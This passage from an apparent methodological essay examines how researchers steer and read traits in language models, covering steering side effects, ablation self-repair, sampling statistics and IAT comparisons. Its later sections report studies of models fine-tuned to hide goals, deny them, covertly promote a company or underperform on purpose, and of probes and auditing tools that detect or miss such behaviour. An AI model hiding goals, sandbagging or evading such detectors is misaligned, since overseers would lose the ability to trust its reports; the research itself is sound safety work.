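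Strong steering can also damage abilities unrelated to personality. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a vector built from successful and failed reasoning severely reduced performance on entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another) at strengths of 1.5 or more, unless the researchers restricted it to questions about contradictions. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes this sort of damage to pushing activations away from their natural values, which makes later layers process them less reliably. A steered model that gives away all its money in a game may therefore have stopped understanding the game rather than become more altruistic.

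### Vectors that work only on average

Tan and others found in 2024 that steering moves a model's behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) followed this up using an older model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about different behaviours. The set on short-sightedness, for example, includes a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 questions and then measured, on 500 others, whether steering strengthened the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour. It did on average, but it weakened that preference on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

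Two geometric properties predicted which sets would be hard to steer. One was disagreement among the examples. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. If two questions give (3, 4) and (3, −4), each difference has length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. The second components cancel out, and the average points well away from both differences. In the sets that were hardest to steer, the differences were typically more than four times as long as their average, compared with about twice as long in the easiest sets.

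The other was overlap between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, which Braun measured with

*d′* = |difference between the group means| / √(average of the two group variances)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the altruistic responses project to 4.2, 4.6 and 5.6, and the selfish ones to −0.8, 1.2 and −1.0. The means are 5 apart and the variances are 0.52 and 1.48, which average 1, so *d′* is 5 and the groups are well separated. If the variances were 25 times as large, *d′* would be 1 and the groups would overlap heavily. Steering was weaker and less reliable in sets with a low *d′*.

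*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative activations had almost no relation to how well steering worked (R² = 0.002). This is probably because the distance, unlike *d′*, isn't adjusted for the spread within each group, although the studies also measured success differently.

Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarity between vectors meant to capture the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet the seven types steered about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. Successful steering therefore can't establish that any one of these vectors is the right direction to read.

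### When nothing happens

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported that removing one layer's contribution could make another layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for many individual attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, although the amount of compensation varied from head to head.

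*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2 small, which should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. The model's margin in favour of that name is 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Someone who ablated only the first three heads might conclude that they hardly mattered.

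Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each remaining head with and without the main heads working. A head is a likely backup if removing it does more damage when the main heads aren't working. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time.

It is not clear whether such heads are held in reserve. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights that are always active. Suppose a later component contributes 1 − 3*λ* to the right answer, where *λ* is the strength of the main component's signal. Normally *λ* is 1, and the later component contributes −2. When a researcher removes the signal, *λ* becomes 0 and the contribution rises to 1. The later component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like a backup switching on.

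Ahmad and colleagues studied judgements of true and false statements in four models, and 68 of the 81 later components they tested followed a straight line of this kind within the natural range. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. But in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), backup heads responded when researchers ablated the main heads completely and not when they cut only the direct connection between the two, so a direct counterweight can't be the whole explanation. Either way, a small effect of ablation doesn't prove that a component or direction is irrelevant. These studies concern names and facts, and how strongly models compensate for the loss of a trait direction is still unknown.

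A model can also visibly recover from steering partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. The model restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering.

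The model could have corrected itself without detecting the added vector. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off the steering and gave the model its own off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so reading the text was enough to prompt a correction. But this doesn't fully explain how the model then stayed on topic. With steering on, responses scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance without any opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed less obvious forms of resistance.

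Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found layers where a concept was present but steering had no effect, because the network had not yet put it into a form that pointed towards particular output words. Steering worked on the same concepts in later layers.

### Controls

No single control answers all of these objections.

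| Control | Objection it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any push of that size would have had the same effect | Whether the vector carries the trait in its label or a related one |
| Shifts within the natural range | The effect occurs only in states the model never reaches | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
| Dose-response curve, including zero | The effect depends on one extreme strength | Whether other traits move along the same curve |
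| Tests of untargeted traits and fluency | The vector changes more than its label implies | Traits that nobody thought to test |
| Steering combined with ablation | Steering takes an abnormal route, or backups hide the effect of ablation | Components that nobody thought to ablate |

Random vectors are a weak control for steering. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.017 (1/√3,584). A random vector of length 20 therefore shifts the altruism projection by only about 0.3, and later layers may barely respond to the rest of the vector. A vector for another trait is a stronger control because the model is more likely to respond to it.

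Researchers can also choose controls whose effects are similar in size to those of the components being tested. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage when ablated as the heads being tested. Ablating these sets exposed the backups no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features associated with self-correction, and ablating them cut restarts by a quarter. Ablating random features that were active as often and as strongly did not reduce restarts.

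*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) measured a dose-response curve by varying the strength and sign of the vector at zero temperature, with a run at zero strength to check for changes caused by the software. Ahmad and colleagues went further by fitting lines to three doses and predicting the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The shape of the curve also matters. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, successful recovery was most common at a moderate strength, so a test at one high strength could have missed it.

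To limit side effects, researchers can compare a steering vector's intended effect with its effect on unrelated text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* divides the gain in the target word's probability by the disturbance to the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, so a vector with twice the gain of another but four times the disturbance is half as efficient.

Combining steering with ablation is the best way to find out whether steering changes behaviour through the same mechanism as an ordinary prompt. Suppose that an altruistic prompt and a steering vector each raise the amount a model gives from $15 to $55. A researcher finds a group of later attention heads whose removal cuts prompted giving to $20 but leaves giving at $15 when there is no prompt or steering. If removing them also cuts steered giving to about $20, steering and prompting depend on the same heads. If steered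 giving stays near $55, the vector works through a different mechanism, and its success is little reason to trust the readout.

### Treatments that reach people through their senses

Psychologists use similar controls for treatments that change more than their target. In trials of psychotherapy, they often give the comparison group the same amount of attention from a therapist but not the technique being tested, because attention alone may help. This control serves the same purpose as steering with a random vector of equal length. Psychologists can also vary the dose and measure outcomes the treatment wasn't meant to change, though, like steering researchers, they can only measure the outcomes they think of. But they have no counterpart to the combined test, because they can't block just one of the ways a treatment affects the mind.

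Psychologists have one advantage here. A film reaches people through their eyes and ears, so it can only put them in a state that experience can produce. Steering may put a model in a state that no input can produce, as the proof by Mishra and colleagues shows. The mediation test described earlier reduces this problem because it holds the trait direction at a value the model reaches without steering, although the resulting combination of activations may still be unusual.

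## What do many copies of a model add?

Most of the interventions described so far depend on running a model twice, once with a change and once without. This works because a researcher can return the model to its state before the first run, which nobody can do with a person.

### Both conditions for one subject

By the second half of an experiment, people remember the first half, may be tired, and have usually got better at the task. In the IAT, the pairing that comes second tends to be harder because people have just practised the opposite one. Suppose someone would average 700 milliseconds with one pairing and 900 with the other, and whichever comes second takes 40 milliseconds longer. The measured difference is 940 − 700 = 240 in one order and 900 − 740 = 160 in the other. Reversing the order for half the participants gives the right average for the group, 200, but leaves every individual's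 score wrong by 40.

A language model has no such carry-over if each run starts with the same weights and an empty conversation. The order of the conditions then makes no difference, and researchers can even run both at once on two machines. (They also have to clear any notes that a chat assistant keeps about earlier conversations, and the model may still recognise a test from its wording.)

Having many copies of a model comes close to solving a basic problem in experiments on people. The effect of a treatment on one subject is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is what the subject does with the treatment and *Y*(0) is what the same subject would do at the same moment without it. Psychologists can observe only one of the two, so they compare groups and learn only the average effect. If a film raises giving by $5 on average, everyone may give $5 more, or half the viewers may give $20 more and the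 other half $10 less.

When a model runs at zero temperature and rounding differences are removed, a researcher can see the outcome for every prompt both with and without steering. This let Braun count the questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way. At higher temperatures, each condition has a range of outcomes, but the researcher can run each one hundreds of times and compare the two ranges.

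### Ten thousand runs

Copies are much less helpful when the aim is to learn about more than one model and a few prompts. Suppose a researcher runs a model 10,000 times, with 500 runs on each of 20 prompts, and averages the altruism readouts. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so each extra run adds less information than a response to a new prompt would. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance in single runs that comes from differences between prompts. If there are *n* runs in total and *m* on each prompt, then

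effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = .5, the 10,000 runs carry as much information as about 40 independent ones, since 10,000 / (1 + 499 × .5) = 10,000 / 250.5 ≈ 40. An error bar calculated as if all 10,000 were independent would be nearly 16 times too short.

The formula can be derived by setting the total variance to 1, with half of it between prompts and half between runs on the same prompt. Averaging over 20 prompts reduces the first half to .5/20, or .025. Averaging over 10,000 runs reduces the second half to .5/10,000, or .00005. The variance of the overall average is therefore .02505, nearly all of it from the choice of prompts. Even unlimited runs on these 20 prompts would be equivalent to only 20/.5 = 40 independent runs, and ten runs per prompt, 200 in all, are already equivalent to 36. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 500 prompts, with 20 runs each,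 would make them equivalent to about 950.

A correlation of .5 is not especially high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times, and the correlations ranged from .50 to .93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations from .59 to .95 on programming problems. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, produced 6,750 answers to 225 short scenarios. Repeated answers at zero temperature were almost always the same, so counting all 6,750 as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The problem also affects activations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating each row of data as independent in one of its measurements would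 have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Researchers can correct for this without estimating *ρ*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data such as exam results from pupils in the same schools. The method adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster before squaring the total, so a cluster of identical answers counts as one observation.

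Using the same prompts in both conditions can also reduce the problem. Suppose the amount a model gives away ranges from $10 to $60 across 20 dilemmas, and steering adds about $20 to each amount. Because the increases hardly depend on the dilemma, their *ρ* is close to zero, and 20 dilemmas are enough to estimate the effect of steering precisely. They are not enough to estimate the model's general level of altruism precisely, because the amounts themselves depend heavily on the dilemma.

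### What the runs are a sample of

How many observations the 10,000 runs provide depends on the claim.

| Claim | Independent evidence in the 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| This model's average on these 20 prompts | 10,000 runs |
| This model's average on prompts like these | 20 prompts, worth about 40 independent runs |
| The average of models trained by the same recipe | 1 training run |
| The average of this developer's models, including later versions | 1 version |
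| The average of language models in general | 1 model |

Researchers who test only one model, however many copies they run, can learn a lot about that model but almost nothing about how models differ, much like a psychologist who tests one person 10,000 times.

The third row is easy to forget because developers usually train a large model only once. Training begins with random weights and presents the data in a random order, so repeating it produces a different model. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed in very similar ways. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the models' next-token predictions. After an early period of agreement, the predictions diverged. Late in training they slowly became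 more alike again, but only in the larger models. Models also agreed less on content words than on function words such as "the" and "of". That could matter for traits, which presumably show more in the choice of content words.

The results of fine-tuning also vary from run to run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found about twice as much variation as the usual error bar implied, because the error bar accounts only for the limited number of test questions. A difference in altruism between two models from different recipes might therefore be no larger than the difference between two from the same recipe. The only way to find out is to train several models with each recipe, which is cheap for small fine-tuned models but too expensive for the largest ones.

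Generalising to later versions of a model is even harder. A developer may change the data, the architecture and the intended character all at once. Researchers therefore need to measure each new version separately, because it is not a random draw from any population.

### Models with a known answer

Training new models can also give researchers a known case to check a measure against, as boiling water does for a thermometer. Psychologists have no person whose true racial attitude they know. The closest they come is teaching participants about invented groups before the test, as in the IAT studies of Niffians and Laapians that Greenwald and colleagues mention. Researchers know what they taught but not what each participant learned, and an attitude formed in a few minutes may differ from one acquired over a lifetime.

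Researchers can plant a trait in a language model by fine-tuning it, then test whether a method finds the trait. They call such models "model organisms", a term biologists use for species such as flies and mice. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all 56 versions not to confess. They gave another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, various tools and had it investigate each version and make ten guesses about what was planted.

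With ordinary chat alone, one of the investigator's ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated many passages of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced it on models that had received the stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so the test doesn't measure how often investigators using these tools would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

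*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms using eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. One version recommended a fictitious company, Bird Labs, to business customers who asked about renting computers. The researchers asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. It denied them all, so its denial of its own goal was false and its other denials were true, even though the wording could be the same. A probe trained on other kinds of falsehood scored the activations. When one false and one true denial were picked at random, the probe scored the false one higher between 90% and 99.7% of the time for five of the versions, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. For the Bird Labs version, a threshold that flagged 2% of true denials caught 94% of false ones.

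That version had also learned to behave normally with non-paying customers. When a non-paying customer asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The model doesn't promote Bird Labs to these customers, so the denial may be true in that setting. The right answer can therefore depend on who is asking, even when the trait was planted. The low rate could still count as a failure, since the weights were the same.

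Seven of the eight versions came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), where the probes had done much worse. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores .50. When ordinary models were prompted to lie, two types of probe had median scores of .85 and .81. On models with planted behaviours, they fell to .52 and .65. Some of the loss probably came from the threshold. Both probes still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the threshold had been set to flag 1% of a standard set of everyday answers, and scores on the planted models may have been higher or lower overall. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each version, using denials they knew to be true. They also had far more varied training data and used probes that read several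 layers and tokens.

### Was the trait there to find?

A test may also miss a planted trait because the training failed to instil it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model did.

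A belief is harder to verify than a behaviour. Cooney and colleagues, for example, trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They had the models translate sentences into languages like French, where grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. On tasks of this kind that were not in the training data, models with a planted belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time when built from one base model and 78% when built from a newer one.

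Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute their probe's worst result, 63%, to the planting. That model had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, and they argue that it may not have believed this about itself when they asked. The explanation is convenient, but they had some evidence for it, since the figure rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The danger is that researchers will look for faults in the planting only when the readout is wrong.

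### Are planted traits easier to find?

A planted trait may also leave traces that a natural one would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models with planted traits to their originals. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of random web text unrelated to the planted material. When they translated this difference into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, they got words like "culinary". An AI investigator that could see these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. The fine-tuning had apparently made the models represent its subject all the time, which is unlikely with a trait that develops gradually among many others. Mixing unrelated text into the training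 data removed most of the effect.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models to have the same three quirks in several ways. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often, yet the quirk was far easier to detect in some versions than in others. When they worked a quirk into data from a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural trait might arise, it was usually among the hardest to detect. They also taught new models a quirk by having them imitate the responses of the directly trained models. A tool that answers questions about activations led to the right quirk in 16.3% of cases with the imitators, compared with 41.1% with the directly trained models. Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent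 effect. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four.

But planting a trait can also make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that some models with planted traits are badly damaged. One group of models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and could no longer explain an answer. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the small models from Szablewski's project with a method that converts activations directly into likely words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the easier its quirk was to read, with a correlation of .76.

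A readout's hit rate on natural traits can be higher or lower than its hit rate on planted ones, because how a trait arises can matter a great deal. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector identified deception almost perfectly when the model was told to deceive, but barely at all when it deceived without being told to. A readout that finds the same trait after several kinds of training deserves more trust than one that has passed a single test, however well.

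### What zero means

A score can put responses in the right order without having a meaningful zero or unit, and Cooney's threshold problem is one example. The dispute over the IAT's zero point, described earlier, shows how hard it is to settle whether a zero is meaningful. The 36 studies that Greenwald and colleagues cite in reply to Blanton each measured three associations, such as self with female, self with good, and female with good. According to their theory, people who associate themselves with both women and good things will tend to associate women with good things. So self-esteem should go with a liking for women in a group that identifies strongly as female. The relation should be reversed in a group that identifies strongly as male, and absent in a group whose average identity score is exactly zero.

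If zero means no difference, the line relating these correlations to the average scores should pass through the origin. With 108 points from 9,808 people, the line missed it by only 0.005 on the *D* scale, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.038. This is good evidence, but it depends on the theory and pools many kinds of IAT, so the zero of the race IAT could still be off.

Activation readouts have no comparable theory behind them, and their zero point is often arbitrary because it depends on the coordinates. In the earlier example, the altruism direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the response at (2, 1) scored 2.0. Imagine a second model in which every activation is shifted by (10, 0) and the later layers are adjusted to cancel the shift, so that its behaviour is identical. The direction is unchanged, but the response now scores 8.0. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface that presents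 any positive score as the trait and any negative score as its opposite. The study supports this with the finding that scores rose linearly as prompts asked for more of a trait, but a linear rise can cross zero at any level of the trait, so it doesn't show that zero separates the trait from its opposite.

This matters a great deal when a researcher compares different models, but not when they compare two responses from one model along one direction, because the same shift affects both responses.

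### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model stores the same information as the first but with the two coordinates swapped. The first model's response at (6, −2) scores 2.0, as before. The second model's equivalent response is at (−2, 6), and the first model's direction gives it 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 6 = 3.6. The two models are equally altruistic but get different scores. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small network that researchers trained several times from scratch on the same images of handwritten digits. Each time, the network learned similar relationships between the images but placed them differently in its activation space. Often the score can't be computed at all, because the two models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

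The obvious remedy is to build the direction separately in each model, as Lu and colleagues recommend for their measure of the default persona. In the swapped model, this gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the score is 2.0 again. But the units can still differ greatly between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that, among texts with the same label, the average variance of an activation's entries was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.1 and roughly 63 to 84. Relative to these, a difference of 2 points is very large in Llama and negligible in Gemma.

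Sadeghi and Becker also translated directions from one model to another. They ran both models on the same neutral texts and fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance after translation, which is impressive given that the map was fitted without labelled examples. For instance, if a model's own probe ranks 90% of pairs correctly, a translated probe that keeps 85% of the 40-point advantage over guessing ranks 84% correctly. The result shows that the translated probe can rank responses within the second model. It doesn't show that a score of 5 means the same in both models, because adding 100 to every score in the second model, or doubling them all, would leave the ranking unchanged.

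Researchers can also express each score relative to reference points within the same model, as Ma and colleagues do when they place neutral behaviour between a trait-suppressing and a trait-promoting extreme. This removes the arbitrary zero and unit, but it assumes that both models act out the extremes equally strongly. If one model responds to the altruistic prompt with great generosity and the other with mild kindness, the same everyday behaviour will score as less altruistic in the first model.

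Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance, which a test has if it measures the same thing in the same way in different populations. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that without it, nobody can treat a model's score on a human personality test as equivalent to a person's. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' questionnaire scores with those of 603,322 people and reports whether each falls within the range of the middle 95%, without assuming that the score means the same thing for a model. Researchers could build similar norms for a readout by measuring many models with the same prompts. They would then know whether a score was unusual, but not whether the trait was the reason.

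### One model, one score

Suppose that a readout gives a new model a score of 60 for deceptiveness. If the score has a standard error of 8 across different prompts and rebuilt directions, the 95% interval runs from about 44 to 76. The researcher also needs comparison models whose true status is known. If similar models with planted deceptiveness average 75, and clean models with the same kind of fine-tuning average 45, then 60 is halfway between them, and the researcher can't tell from the score whether the new model is deceptive.

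Even a score well above a good threshold can mislead if the trait is rare. Suppose a readout flags 94% of deceptive models and 2% of honest ones, and 1 in 100 models is deceptive. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 94 of the 100 deceptive ones and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 32% of the flagged models would be deceptive.

Running the same readout on more copies of a flagged model would hardly help, because every copy has whatever caused the false alarm, such as an unusually guarded way of writing. A different test with the same hit and false-alarm rates could help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. About 88 deceptive models and 4 honest ones would then fail both tests, so 96% of the models that failed both would be deceptive.

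## Does a readout show the model's own trait or its knowledge of the trait?

A readout can correctly detect cruelty in a model's activations without showing whether cruelty is the model's own trait. A model that writes dialogue for a murderer has to represent cruelty somewhere in its activations, even if it would never treat a user cruelly. Psychologists have long argued about a similar problem with the IAT, because people know their culture's common attitudes toward a group whether or not they share them.

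### Personal attitudes and cultural knowledge

Arkes and Tetlock asked in the title of a 2004 article whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the IAT. Jackson presumably knows the common stereotypes about Black Americans as well as anyone. If that knowledge links Black faces to unpleasant words in his memory, he could be slow to pair those faces with pleasant words even if he doesn't dislike anybody. They also argued that the negative feelings behind a score might be guilt or sympathy over how society has treated a group. Some people may also associate a group with poverty or crime because they know the statistics, and that association need not be irrational.

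Olson and Fazio tried to fix the test in the same year. When the labels on the screen are "pleasant" and "unpleasant", someone who hates chocolate but knows that most people love it may sort by what most people find pleasant. Olson and Fazio changed the labels to "I like" and "I don't like", and stopped marking answers to those items as errors, since nobody else can say what a participant likes. White participants showed less racial bias on this personalised IAT than on the ordinary one. In further experiments, its scores agreed better with what people said about their attitudes. Both results make sense if the ordinary test picks up cultural knowledge. But the new labels also prompt people to consider what they like, as a questionnaire does, and that alone could explain the better agreement.

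Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, calls the choice between personal preferences and cultural processes "ill-posed", because attitudes reflect both. In an example Jost borrows from the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, nobody would deny that an Indian person's love of spicy pickles is a genuine attitude just because it has a cultural origin. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No place for nostalgia in science*, had already told Arkes and Tetlock that calling a result a mere association doesn't rule out implicit prejudice.

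Some evidence also supports Jost. Nosek and Hansen found in 2008 that IAT scores were more closely related to people's own stated attitudes than to their awareness of their culture's. Jackson would probably pass the test, since Jost reports that, on average, Black liberals show no implicit racial bias, while White conservatives show a strong preference for White people. The groups differ by 1.31 standard deviations. If both groups' scores are normally distributed and equally spread, a random White conservative would score higher than a random Black liberal about 82% of the time. A test of stereotypes that everybody knows should not separate the groups like this, unless they also differ in how often they encounter the stereotypes.

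Jost is right that a cultural origin doesn't make an attitude less genuine, but this doesn't fully answer Arkes and Tetlock. Someone who loves pickles and someone who only knows that other people love them may both associate pickles with pleasure, but only the first eats them. The important difference is whether the association guides the person's own choices, wherever it came from.

### Four uses of one sentence

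Where a trait came from is even less helpful with a language model, since nearly everything it represents about cruelty or warmth comes from text that other people wrote. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that this probably requires representing people's emotions, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to write the replies of one character, a helpful assistant. The model can still represent other people in detail, which it must do to answer questionnaires on behalf of 272 students.

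A trait direction built from role-play prompts may track the trait in the text, the role the model is playing, or a lasting disposition of the assistant. It is hard to tell which because the prompts, which are meant to reveal the disposition, change the trait in the text and the role together.

Suppose that a model writes the sentence "Tell him that nobody will ever love him" in four settings.

| Setting | Are the words cruel? | Is the model playing a cruel part? | Is the assistant recommending cruelty? |
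|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted, when a user asks what an old letter says | Yes | No | No |
| Condemned, as an example of terrible advice | Yes | No | No |
| Spoken by the villain of a story | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offered as advice to a user whose brother broke a bicycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A readout that tracks cruel words will be high in all four settings. One that tracks the role the model is playing will be high for the villain and the advice, and only a readout of what the assistant recommends will be high for the advice alone. Even that readout would not establish a disposition, a tendency across many situations, because a user may have tricked a normally kind assistant into giving the advice.

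The position of the reading also matters, because a model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If the model writes a cruel sentence and then condemns it, the condemnation can't affect the activations on that sentence. To test whether a readout distinguishes a cruel sentence the model condemns from one it doesn't, researchers have to put the condemnation first or read the activations on the tokens after the sentence.

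### Quotation and endorsement

The closest experiments to this example concern dangerous requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built a direction for harmfulness in each of five models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On a broad test, a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one at least 99.6% of the time. Schwarz then had language models write pairs of requests on the same topic, and checked by hand that one was harmful and the other legitimate. For example, one request might ask for help spreading a malicious program and the other for help analysing it after an attack. On the main set of 70 pairs, the figure dropped to 70% to 86%. The original thresholds still flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

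When Schwarz trained new readouts on matched pairs in three of the models, the readouts could make the distinction. The activations already contained the information, but the direction produced by the broad comparison mostly failed to capture it. A cruelty direction built from cruel and kind responses could fail in the same way when the model quotes a cruel sentence. An obvious remedy is to include quoted and condemned cruelty among the examples that should score low.

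Even a readout that passes such a test may be relying on nearby words such as "terrible". *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested ordinary text classifiers on sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English that either used a slur against women or condemned its use. With the slur masked, the best classifier correctly classified all 72 sentences that condemned it and misclassified only 14 of the 72 that used it. An activation readout therefore has to outperform a classifier given only the words. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) did so on requests that included safe ones with dangerous-sounding wording. They ranked between 88% and 93% of pairs correctly, compared with 73% for the best text classifier. But on another set of requests, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of those that only sounded dangerous when used with their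 default threshold.

The choice of layer also matters, because a readout from an early layer is more likely to detect an emotion word than the meaning of the sentence it appears in. Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories about characters who felt them. In early layers, these vectors responded similarly whether a user reported feeling an emotion or reported not feeling it. In later layers, the response to the report of not feeling it dropped almost to zero.

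### Own traits and other people's

A direction labelled "warmth" could also reflect how warm the user seems. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) trained probes to read a model's impression of how warm and competent a message's writer is. Sun and Zhang needed separate vectors for a model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this distinction. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, so that an excited human might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They then computed vectors for each speaker's emotion from each speaker's turns. The vector for the current speaker's sadness was nearly at right angles to the one for the other speaker's sadness. But the current-speaker vectors were much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and this was still true when the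 speakers were renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore represents the current speaker separately from the other speaker, but has no separate direction for the assistant. A readout along the current-speaker direction would exclude the cruelty of a user the model is replying to, but would include the cruelty of a villain whose lines the model is writing.

Another test is to read the activations before the model writes anything. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who was annoyed by a useless answer. They read the emotion vectors at the end of the message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the message. The reading at the colon therefore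 reflects the coming reply more than the user's message. The words of the reply can't be its source, since none exist yet. The model could still be playing a role, though, because a model about to write a villain's speech may well represent cruelty at the colon too.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that lasts throughout a conversation. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of the cases where the character was hiding it and 39% of those where the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a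 form that a linear probe can't detect, or the model may retrieve the emotion from earlier text only when it is relevant.

### Before there was an assistant

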